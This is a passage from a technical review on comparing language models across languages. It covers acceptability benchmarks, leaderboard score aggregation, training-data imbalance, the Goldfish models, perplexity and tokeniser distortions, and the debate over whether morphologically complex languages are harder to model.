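| Russian, in-domain | 0.53 | 0.57 (combined answers) | 0.93 |
| Chinese | 0.590 | 0.651 (average individual) | 0.91 |
| Japanese, textbooks and handbooks | 0.461 | 0.384 (average individual) | 1.20 |
| Japanese, textbooks and handbooks | 0.461 | 0.437 (majority) | 1.05 |
| Japanese, journals | 0.507 | 0.653 (average individual) | 0.78 |
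| Japanese, journals | 0.507 | 1.000 (majority) | 0.51 |

The ratio of the same Japanese model's score to the human score ranges from 0.51 to 1.20, depending on the test set. The lowest ratio reflects a human score that was guaranteed to be 1 because Someya and colleagues deleted disputed journal sentences.

The similarity between the Russian and Chinese ratios doesn't mean much because they are calculated differently. For Chinese, Hu and colleagues divide an ensemble's score by that of individual people, while the Russian ratio compares single models with people's combined answers.

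Dividing by the human score also adds its uncertainty to the model's. Someya and colleagues checked only 200 of the textbook and handbook sentences with native speakers. If about 83% of those were acceptable, as in the full set, the 95% interval for the majority's score of 0.437 runs from roughly 0.30 to 0.57. The ratio of 1.05 could then be from about 0.8 to 1.5, even if the model's score were exact.

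Collecting human scores in the same way everywhere would remove some of these problems. Researchers could compare each person's answers with other speakers' labels, using the same sentences they give the model. But unless the human judges get as much practice with the labels as a fine-tuned model, a model-to-human score ratio above 1 may mean only that the model matches a textbook author's preferences better than they do. A low human score can also mean that the sentences are subtle or that the labels are bad. Dividing the model's score by the human score treats both cases alike, although only subtle sentences require more grammatical skill.

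### Testing the same thing in every language

Researchers can also test the same phenomenon in every language instead of adjusting scores afterwards. Jumelet and colleagues did this with agreement, and Güven and colleagues with words like "anymore". This keeps the mix of phenomena constant, but not the difficulty. According to Barmina and colleagues, 9 of the 11 models tested on the Danish agreement pairs got all of them right. These perfect scores can't be used to rank the nine models in Danish, and they don't show that the models are better at Danish than at a language with more complicated agreement.

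Many rules also have no counterpart in most other languages, such as those for Japanese respectful verbs and Chinese "ba". In Khmer, a number needs a classifier, a word that depends on the kind of thing being counted. One published example from *M-GATE* has a classifier that doesn't go with clothing, but its English translation, "I bought two sets of clothes", contains no error.

A matched test has to leave out rules that the languages don't share. The more languages it covers, the fewer rules they have in common and the less of each language's grammar it can test. If the shared rules are mostly those of European languages, a model may score well in Japanese while knowing little about what makes Japanese different. Benchmark builders could publish separate scores for shared and language-specific rules, but only the shared-rule score would be suitable for comparisons between languages.

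Translating the test sentences keeps their topic and meaning similar, but an error in one language often disappears in translation. Researchers could translate only the acceptable sentences and then introduce errors that break the rules of each language. This would match the vocabulary and subject matter, though the errors would still differ in difficulty.

Translation quality can also vary. *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (2026) compares two machine-translated versions, EU20 and Okapi, of English tests of knowledge and reasoning. On two of the tests, MMLU and ARC, an automatic measure of translation quality favoured EU20 by small margins in all ten languages. On a third, which asks for the best continuation of a text, Okapi may suit the colloquial style better in some Romance languages. A model could therefore score lower in one language partly because the translation is worse. Ingimundarson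 and colleagues found that even two Icelandic leaderboards use different machine translations of ARC, so their ARC scores aren't directly comparable.

Because no scale of grammatical difficulty applies to all languages, *M-GATE* includes a separate task for comparing them. A model translates 100 English sentences into each of 29 languages and then back into English. Three language models rate from 1 to 5 how well the final English version preserves the original meaning. On a sample of 300 translations, their average ratings correlated strongly (0.78) with those of three professional annotators.

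Round-trip translation uses the same starting sentences and the same final comparison for every language, which makes it much fairer than comparing unrelated grammar tests. But it measures whether meaning is preserved, and an ungrammatical translation can still be translated back into the original English. If a model used a respectful Japanese verb for the wrong person, "Mary praised Professor Ito" might come back unchanged. The meaning of the same English sentence can also be harder to preserve in some languages than in others. Finnish has one pronoun, "hän", for both "he" and "she", so a translation into Finnish may lose information that German would keep. The task therefore supports conclusions about how well a model preserves the meaning of English sentences when translating through each language, but not about grammar.

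### How leaderboards combine languages and tasks

Leaderboards face the same problem when they reduce many tests to one number. Nielsen designed ScandEval, now called EuroEval, to take chance into account. For each model and dataset, the program repeats the following steps ten times:

1. It chooses a new random seed.
2. It fine-tunes the model on the training set.
3. It draws a new test set from the original one, with replacement, so that some sentences appear more than once and others not at all.
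4. It calculates the model's score.

The result is the average of the ten scores, with a 95% confidence interval. The procedure accounts for random variation in both the training and the choice of test sentences, whereas most experiments with CoLA-style corpora repeat only the training. But more runs can't replace more test sentences. If the interval reflects only the precision of the average across runs, it will shrink with every additional run, even though the test set is no larger. The spread of the scores is a better guide to the uncertainty due to the choice of sentences.

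In the 2023 version, ScandEval averaged a model's scores on the datasets for each task in a language, then averaged the tasks to get a score for the language, then averaged the languages. Each language counted equally, however many datasets it had. Nielsen averaged across languages to encourage models for the Scandinavian languages as a group instead of for a single language. A model with 0.80 in Danish and 0.40 in Icelandic would therefore get the same result as one with 0.60 in both, even if the Icelandic tests were harder.

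EuroEval covered 18 European languages when Ingimundarson and colleagues reviewed it. It fine-tunes encoders such as BERT but prompts generative models, with or without a few labelled examples, so a gap between the two kinds of model may come from the method. The tests also differ between languages. For Icelandic grammar, EuroEval includes ScaLA as well as sentences from a corpus of corrected errors and a set of linguists' examples, though not all its datasets are official. *Fietje* (2024), a paper about a Dutch language model, notes that ScandEval ran some tasks on only part of the test set to save computing costs, which readers of the leaderboard might not notice.

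Averaging ranks instead of scores prevents a test with widely spread scores from dominating the result. But ranks ignore the size of the differences. Suppose two models have these scores:

| Model | Danish | Swedish | Icelandic | Average score | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.67 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 1.33 |

Model A has the higher average score, but B has the better average rank because of two leads of 0.01, which could easily be due to chance. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes a study in which the method of combining scores changed which system came first in about 30% of 296 real comparisons of language systems. Another disadvantage of ranks is that adding a new model to a leaderboard can change the average ranks of all the others.

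de Vries, Wieling and Nissim, in *DUMB*, a Dutch benchmark presented in 2023, use relative error reduction instead. They compare each model with a fixed, strong baseline and ask what share of the baseline's errors it avoids:

$$\text{relative error reduction} = \frac{\text{model score} - \text{baseline score}}{1 - \text{baseline score}}$$

If the baseline scores 0.90 and the model scores 0.92, the model reduces the error by 0.02 / 0.10, or 20%. An improvement from 0.60 to 0.62 reduces it by only 5%. De Vries and colleagues argue that a small gain on a test with high scores can be better evidence of a good model than an equal gain on a test with low scores. Because the baseline doesn't change, later studies can use it even if they test different models.

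The formula treats every point below a perfect score as an error the model could remove. If wrong labels limit even the best model to 0.90, an improvement from 0.85 to 0.88 counts as a 20% reduction, although the model has removed 60% of the errors it could remove. Disputed labels would make this a particular concern for an acceptability test, but DUMB's nine tasks, which include sentiment analysis and question answering, do not include one.

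The measure can be applied to results from acceptability corpora, with some caution. In Mikhailov and colleagues' experiments, multilingual BERT scored 0.41 in English and 0.36 in Italian, while RemBERT scored 0.65 and 0.52. With multilingual BERT as the baseline, RemBERT's relative error reduction is 41% in English and 25% in Italian. RemBERT therefore improves on multilingual BERT more in English than in Italian, but it isn't necessarily better at English, because the result also depends on how good the baseline is in each language.

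### Comparing models within a language

When two models judge the same sentences, the base rate, sources and labels are the same for both. The comparison also needs fewer sentences. Suppose model A judges 850 of 1,000 sentences correctly and model B 820. If each had been tested on a different 1,000 sentences, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −0.3 to 6.3 percentage points, so they might be equally good.

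McNemar's test, which Baygin and colleagues recommend for comparing two classifiers on one test set, uses the sentences that only one model got right. If model A alone was right on 50 sentences and model B alone on 20, chance is an unlikely explanation. Two equally good models should each be right alone on about 35, and a split this uneven would occur less than once in 1,000 tests. Unrelated Italian and Russian sentences cannot be paired in this way.

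Comparing models within each language can also reveal that a model is weak in one of the languages. In Xing and colleagues' prompting experiments, Qwen2.5-72B scored higher than GPT-4o on in-domain English (0.738 compared with 0.666) but much lower on in-domain Russian (0.269 compared with 0.444). GPT-4o also led on the machine-generated Russian sentences. Even if the Russian tests are harder, that alone wouldn't explain why the models' order changed. Qwen's lower Russian scores may be partly due to a tendency to accept unacceptable sentences. Its accuracy and MCC imply that it identified fewer than a quarter of the unacceptable in-domain sentences, while GPT-4o identified about 40%.

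Comparing one model's scores across languages can be misleading. Xing and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek-V3 underperformed in Japanese, but its Japanese MCCs of 0.400 and 0.675 were almost the same as the 0.405 and 0.660 of GPT-4o, which they describe as consistent across languages. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy in Japanese was only one to three percentage points lower than GPT-4o's. Its Japanese looks weak mainly next to its own Chinese score of 0.711, which comes from a different kind of test.

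*M-GATE* recommends using its grammar scores to find the best model for a language or to follow progress in that language as new models appear. But even a shared test can favour some models, in this case because its sentences were chosen for having misled a panel of models. *M-GATE* therefore rescored all the models on sentences chosen without a given company's panel model. When their own company's panel model was left out, Meta's models gained 0.11 in MCC relative to the others, and those from DeepSeek and xAI gained 0.07, while the scores of Google's and OpenAI's models hardly changed.

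## Comparing languages when training data and tokenisers differ

If a model scores lower on an Icelandic test than on an equally difficult German one, the cause may lie in the model. It may have seen little Icelandic text, or mostly poor text, or its tokeniser may cut Icelandic words into many small pieces. The cause may also be Icelandic itself, if it is harder for language models to learn however much text they get.

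### How much text each language gets

The developers of a few multilingual models have published how much text they used in each language, and the amounts are extremely uneven. *Goldfish* (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2024) gives figures for two models from 2022. XGLM's training data contain 71 gigabytes of Norwegian but only 0.01 gigabytes of Quechua, which has more native speakers (7.3 million compared with 5.4 million). BLOOM's training data come to 1.61 terabytes, but only 0.07 megabytes (about 35 pages at 2,000 characters a page) are in Akan, a West African language with 8.1 million native speakers.

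The amount of training text can also differ greatly between larger languages. Chinese has the second-largest share of BLOOM's training text and Russian has very little, according to *Apples to Apples?* (2026), a study of how to compare language models across languages. If BLOOM scored higher on the Chinese acceptability corpus than on the Russian one, the difference in training text alone could be the reason.

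Güven and colleagues had such figures for only two of the model families they tested, Goldfish and Apertus. About 40% of Apertus's training text is in languages other than English. For other models, researchers often use a language's share of Common Crawl as a stand-in, but developers filter web text and add other sources. Chang and colleagues looked for collections in particular languages, and for each of 106 languages they ended up with more text than there is in FineWeb2, a large dataset of filtered web pages.

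The quality of the text varies too. Programs that sort web pages by language are unreliable for small languages, so a collection may include pages in the wrong language. One language's text may come mainly from news and another's from social media. Chang and colleagues dropped languages for which the only text they found was the Bible.

Training on other languages at the same time can help or hurt. Chang and colleagues conclude from earlier research that it can help a language with little text, especially if the other languages are related or similar and the model is large enough. In the survey *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models*, Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026) expect it to hurt when the languages are too different for the model's capacity. All the languages share the same weights, so an adjustment that improves predictions in one language can make them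 worse in another.

### Models trained on matched amounts of text

To make comparisons between languages fairer, Chang and colleagues built the 1,154 monolingual Goldfish models, which cover 350 languages. They trained each model on 5 megabytes, 10 megabytes, 100 megabytes or 1 gigabyte of text, or on all the available text if that was less than 1 gigabyte. Only 83 languages had enough text for the 1-gigabyte version.

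A megabyte of text holds more content in some languages than in others. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, an unaccented English letter takes one byte, an Arabic letter two and a Chinese character three. Languages also need different numbers of characters to express the same thing. A language's byte premium combines both effects and is the number of bytes it needs for a text, divided by the number English needs for the same content. Khmer has a byte premium of 3.91, so the Khmer counterpart of 100 megabytes of English is 391 megabytes. Chang and colleagues used byte premiums to adjust the sizes of all their datasets.

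The amount of training text makes a large difference to the English models' output. Given the prompt "Goldfish are", the model trained on 5 megabytes of text produced "a few years of the most of the most of the most". The model trained on 100 megabytes produced "a great way to get your fish in the wild", which is odd but grammatical.

Chang and colleagues then compared the Goldfish with much larger multilingual models on FLORES-200, a set of about 2,000 sentences translated into some 200 languages. They measured how improbable each model found the second half of a sentence after reading the first half, which gave multilingual models a chance to recognise the language. They also built simple bigram models, which predict each token only from the one before it. Lower scores are better:

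| Text used for the Goldfish model | Languages | Goldfish | Bigram model | XGLM, 4.5B | MaLA-500, 10B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB | 73 | 76.9 | 112.3 | 78.6 | 84.7 |
| 100 MB | 22 | 102.7 | 132.6 | 143.9 | 121.7 |
| 5 or 10 MB | 5 | 130.5 | 148.3 | 183.1 | 135.0 |

XGLM nearly matched the Goldfish models in languages with plenty of text, but in the two groups with less text it did worse on average than the bigram models. BLOOM, with 7.1 billion parameters, did worse than the bigram model in 20 of its 46 languages. These failures can't be due to the languages, because the Goldfish models, with at most 125 million parameters each, predicted the same sentences better.

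The Goldfish models beat the 4.5-billion-parameter XGLM in 60 of 102 languages, but the 7.5-billion-parameter XGLM in only 2 of 30. The larger XGLM may have done better because it covers fewer languages, because it has more parameters, or because its 30 languages mostly have a lot of text. The comparison doesn't show which of these mattered.

A Goldfish model can therefore help explain a low acceptability score, as the Icelandic one did for Llama's score on minimal pairs. Comparing the two models is less informative when both fail. The Goldfish models are also poor at tasks other than predicting text, and they performed at about chance on three reasoning benchmarks.

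Chang and colleagues matched the estimated amount of content across languages but could not match the topics or the quality of the writing, and they doubt that perfect comparability is possible. A gap between two Goldfish models therefore does not measure how hard the two languages are.

### Why perplexity per token misleads

Perplexity is the most common measure of how well a model predicts text. It is based on surprisal, which is 1 bit for a token the model gives a probability of 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4, and so on. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal per token, so a model with a perplexity of 64 predicts the text as well as one that gives each token in it a probability of 1/64.

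The trouble is the average. Suppose two models read the same sentence in two languages and give it the same total probability, 1 in 2<sup>60</sup>, but one tokeniser cuts it into 10 tokens and the other into 20:

| | Tokens | Total surprisal | Surprisal per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 10 | 60 bits | 6 bits | 64 |
| Language B | 20 | 60 bits | 3 bits | 8 |

The second model seems eight times better by perplexity, although both models predicted the sentence equally well. A tokeniser that splits a language's text into small pieces therefore makes the model's perplexity look good, even if those pieces make the language harder to learn.

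*Apples to Apples?* reports that GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on English, has a lower perplexity in Russian than in English, Chinese or Arabic. Yet GPT-2 chose the right verb form in 97% of English minimal pairs and only 43% of Russian ones. GPT-2's tokeniser has few Russian words in its vocabulary, so it splits Russian text into letters or single bytes. In UTF-8, every Russian letter takes two bytes, and the first is always one of two values, so a model can predict it easily even if it has learned no Russian. BLOOM also had its lowest perplexity in Russian, although its training data contained little Russian.

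To isolate the effect, *Apples to Apples?* compares 50 small models, covering ten languages with five tokenisers each. The tokenisers' vocabularies range from 8,192 to 81,920 tokens. In every language, models with smaller vocabularies had lower perplexities. The correlation between the number of tokens in the test text and perplexity was −0.93.

### Bits per character, per byte and per sentence

Dividing the total surprisal by the number of characters or bytes removes the tokeniser from the denominator. Either unit works for comparing two models on the same Finnish text, because the text has the same number of characters and bytes for both. Between languages, those numbers change. In this invented example, three models give the same sentence the same total surprisal, 72 bits:

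| Language | Characters | Bytes | Bits per character | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 36 | 36 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Chinese | 10 | 30 | 7.2 | 2.4 |
| Khmer | 47 | 141 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Bits per character make Chinese look worst because one Chinese character carries as much information as several letters. Bits per byte bring Chinese close to English but make Khmer look four times as good, only because UTF-8 uses so many bytes to encode it. *Apples to Apples?* found both distortions. Chinese came last on both measures, and languages whose text took more characters or bytes tended to do better (correlations of −0.81 for characters and −0.94 for bytes).

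The remaining option is to compare the total surprisal of the same text in translation, without dividing it, so that the unit is the content of the sentence. *Apples to Apples?* found no significant correlation between these totals and the number of characters (−0.38), bytes (0.14) or tokens (−0.19). But with only ten languages, the first two correlations would have needed to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so text length may still have some influence. The results for BLOOM are more convincing. The totals ranked four languages by how much training text each had, while perplexity put Russian first.

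Total surprisal depends on the translation, though. Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026), in *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations*, point out that surprisal measures how predictable the wording is, and the same meaning can be worded in many ways. A wordy translation raises the total. In their experiments, French had a lower surprisal per token than English but the highest total, because the French translations were long.

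Poelman and de Lhoneux also tested English sentences that each had four German versions, two ordinary translations and two that paraphrased those as freely as possible. For 47% of the sentences, the English surprisal per token fell between the lowest and highest German values, so which language looked easier depended on the German version chosen. Average surprisal was lower in each of the four original German sets (6.43 to 6.64) than in English (6.91). But choosing the most predictable German version of every sentence lowered the German average to 5.89, and choosing the least predictable raised it to 7.23, above the English average.

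*Apples to Apples?* repeats the experiment with totals and only the two ordinary translations, on the grounds that free paraphrases often differ slightly in meaning. For example, "Can you play chess?" may be about whether there is a board, unlike "Do you know how to play chess?" English had the lower total every time, even against the more predictable German translation of each sentence. The order was unstable with 100 sentences or fewer and settled at about 500. Bits per character and per byte were just as stable but ranked the two languages differently, so stability doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

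Leaving out the paraphrases made consistency easier to achieve. But nobody would produce a test set of the most predictable wordings by accident, so totals over several hundred ordinary translations seem good enough to detect large gaps between languages. A small gap may reflect the translators' style.

### Whether some languages are harder to learn

In *Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?*, Cotterell, Mielke and colleagues (2018) trained the same kinds of model on 21 languages of Europarl, a collection of translated speeches from the European Parliament. They divided each language's total surprisal by the number of characters in the English version, so that all the languages had the same denominator. The models did worse in some languages than in others.

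According to Cotterell and colleagues, the main cause was inflection, meaning the endings and other changes to words that mark things like case, number and tense. To test this, they replaced every word with its dictionary form and trained the models again. Shani and colleagues report that this largely removed the link between rich inflection and poor performance. But using dictionary forms also deletes information. A Finnish case ending may express what English expresses with a preposition, and the replacement removes the ending but keeps the preposition. Cotterell and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether the poor performance was due to the models or to text in some languages containing more information.

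A year later, Mielke, Cotterell and colleagues (2019), in *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?*, extended the comparison to 69 languages from 13 families, using Bible translations. They estimated each language's difficulty with a statistical model that accounts for gaps in the translations and differences in difficulty between verses. Shani and colleagues report that the number of different word forms in a text predicted difficulty better than descriptions of a language's grammar did. Inflection could still be a cause, since a language with many endings also has many word forms.

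Later research has concentrated on agglutinative and fusional languages. Agglutinative languages such as Turkish tend to use a separate suffix for each piece of grammatical information. For example, "evlerimizde" ("in our houses") consists of "ev" ("house"), "ler" (plural), "imiz" ("our") and "de" ("in"). Fusional languages such as Russian tend to combine several pieces in one ending. In "knigam" ("to books"), "-am" marks both the plural and the dative case.

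Arnett and Bergen (2024), in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, first confirmed that models do worse in agglutinative languages. They found the gap in published results for several multilingual models and in 1,989 small monolingual models of 252 languages, which had been matched by number of training tokens. They then tested three explanations:

- Tokenisers might cut agglutinative words in the wrong places. In fact, they found the boundary between the stem and the suffix more often in agglutinative languages (66.3%) than in fusional ones (53.3%).
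- Tokenisers might use their vocabulary less efficiently in agglutinative languages. The same texts did take 3.5% more tokens, but this was unrelated to perplexity. A measure of how evenly the tokens were used explained only a small part of the gap.
- The models might have received less content. Arnett and Bergen tested this with the Goldfish models, whose training data account for byte premiums. Perplexity was still higher in agglutinative languages (143.6 compared with 132.6), but the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.077).

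They conclude that differences in the amount of training data explain the gap, and that the way a language builds words does not make it harder for a model.

Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, dispute this. If agglutinative and fusional languages were equally easy, a gap as large as the one in the Goldfish models would occur by chance in about one in 13 experiments, which is too rare to show that there is no gap. The Goldfish models also differ from the earlier models in their languages, training text and vocabulary size, so these differences, rather than the byte adjustment, may have narrowed the gap. The whole comparison also uses perplexity, which depends on the tokeniser.

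Poelman and colleagues also question the result on boundaries within words, because it covers only one boundary per word. When they checked longer Hungarian words, the tokeniser split them at 71% of the boundaries between stem and suffix but only 44% of those between two suffixes. English showed a similar drop, but agglutinative languages have more words with several suffixes.

Poelman and colleagues also question the byte premium itself. A language that strings suffixes together may need more bytes partly because its writing reflects the structure of its words. Giving it extra text would then compensate for the effect of its grammar and hide that effect. To separate the effect of grammar from that of the extra text, they propose training two models for each language, one on a fixed number of bytes and one on that number multiplied by the byte premium, with everything else the same.

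Poelman and colleagues hypothesise another reason why agglutinative languages could be harder for models to learn: after a given piece of a word, more continuations are about equally likely. Finnish "kirj" can continue as "kirja" ("book"), "kirje" ("letter") or "kirjasto" ("library"). On a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 means that all continuations are equally common, English scored 16, German 26, Finnish 37 and Estonian 40 in Europarl. They did not test whether these scores predict how well models learn each language.

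Other recent studies haven't settled the matter. In *Anything Goes?* (2025), small models trained on matching sentences had the highest perplexity in Arabic and the lowest in Chinese. Russian, Turkish and Arabic all had higher perplexities than English with its tokens reordered within groups of three. This result is mainly a reason to be cautious about perplexity, since scrambled English is clearly not a simpler language than Turkish. Shani and colleagues think that most gaps come from tokenisers, text encoding and training data, because the gaps often shrink when researchers control for these factors. *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* (2026) makes a weaker claim, that it is unclear whether models can learn all languages equally well.

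The amount of training text probably matters far more for acceptability scores than the type of language. The disputed gap between the two types is about 8% in perplexity. By contrast, the Turkish Goldfish model's accuracy on Güven and colleagues' polarity pairs rose from 63% to 93% when its training text increased from 100 megabytes to a gigabyte.

### Test sentences in the training text

A model can also score well because the test sentences were in its training data. This would distort comparisons between languages if, for example, the English test sentences appeared on many websites and the Icelandic ones did not. CoLA is older and more widely used than the other corpora, so it has had more chances to end up in training data.

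The effect of test sentences appearing in training data depends on the testing method. A prompted model could have memorised a sentence together with its label. When a minimal pair is made by altering a real sentence, the training data may contain the original but not the altered version, which is why Taktasheva and colleagues filtered their Russian pairs. Exposure doesn't guarantee a high score, though, since mTk had trained on CoLA and still did badly in English.

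There is little evidence on how leakage varies by language. Chang and colleagues excluded the FLORES sentences from the Goldfish training data and then searched for any that remained. In 98% of the languages, they found fewer than 10 of the 2,000 sentences. Leakage therefore can't explain much of the Goldfish results, but the same can't be assumed of models whose training data are secret. To test those models, researchers could commission the same number of new sentences in each language and check whether each model's score drops more in some languages than in others.

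### An experiment that would isolate the language

To find out whether a language itself is harder to model, a researcher would have to train a separate model for each language on translations of the same text, using the same architecture and the same number of passes through the text. Trying several vocabulary sizes in each language and comparing the best results would be fairer than using the same tokeniser settings for all of them, because Turkish may need a larger vocabulary than English. The researcher would then measure total surprisal on new parallel text and run grammatical tests of matched difficulty.

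The 50 models in *Apples to Apples?* come close to this design. Each was trained on the same 2.3 million sentences in one of ten languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, Finnish, French, German, Korean, Polish, Russian and Turkish.

Güven and colleagues tested models in seven languages, all from the same collection, on their polarity pairs at successive stages of training. All seven ended up well above chance, so about 20 million words are enough to learn the basic pattern. The Turkish model was the slowest and rose above chance only at the fourth stage. Güven and colleagues suspect that the tokeniser caused the delay. In "Ahmet hiçbir şey yapmadı" ("Ahmet didn't do anything"), the negation is the suffix "ma" inside the verb, and removing it gives the unacceptable "Ahmet hiçbir şey yaptı". If the tokeniser merges "ma" with neighbouring letters in different ways in different verbs, the model has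 to learn the negation separately for each merged form. Researchers could check this by retraining the Turkish model with a tokeniser that always keeps "ma" separate and seeing whether it catches up with the others.

Computing power is not the main obstacle at this size. Training all 1,154 Goldfish models took less than 1/1,900 of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Training each of the 50 models with three random seeds would mean only 150 small models.

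Parallel text is much harder to get. Film and television subtitles supply 87% of the words in the ten-language collection, so the models are trained on a lot of dialogue and little expository prose. Much of the text is also translated, and translation can affect what a model learns. In *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026), no English model trained on text translated from other languages predicted English as well as a model trained on original English text. The results also varied with the source language. On English web pages, the perplexities of the models trained on 100 megabytes ranged from 38 to 79. If most of the subtitles were originally English, the English model would have an advantage unrelated to English grammar.

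Each additional language reduces the number of sentences available in all of them. A second collection in *Apples to Apples?* covers only Arabic, Chinese and English. It has 383 million English words, compared with 19 million in the first, but about 80% of them come from United Nations documents.
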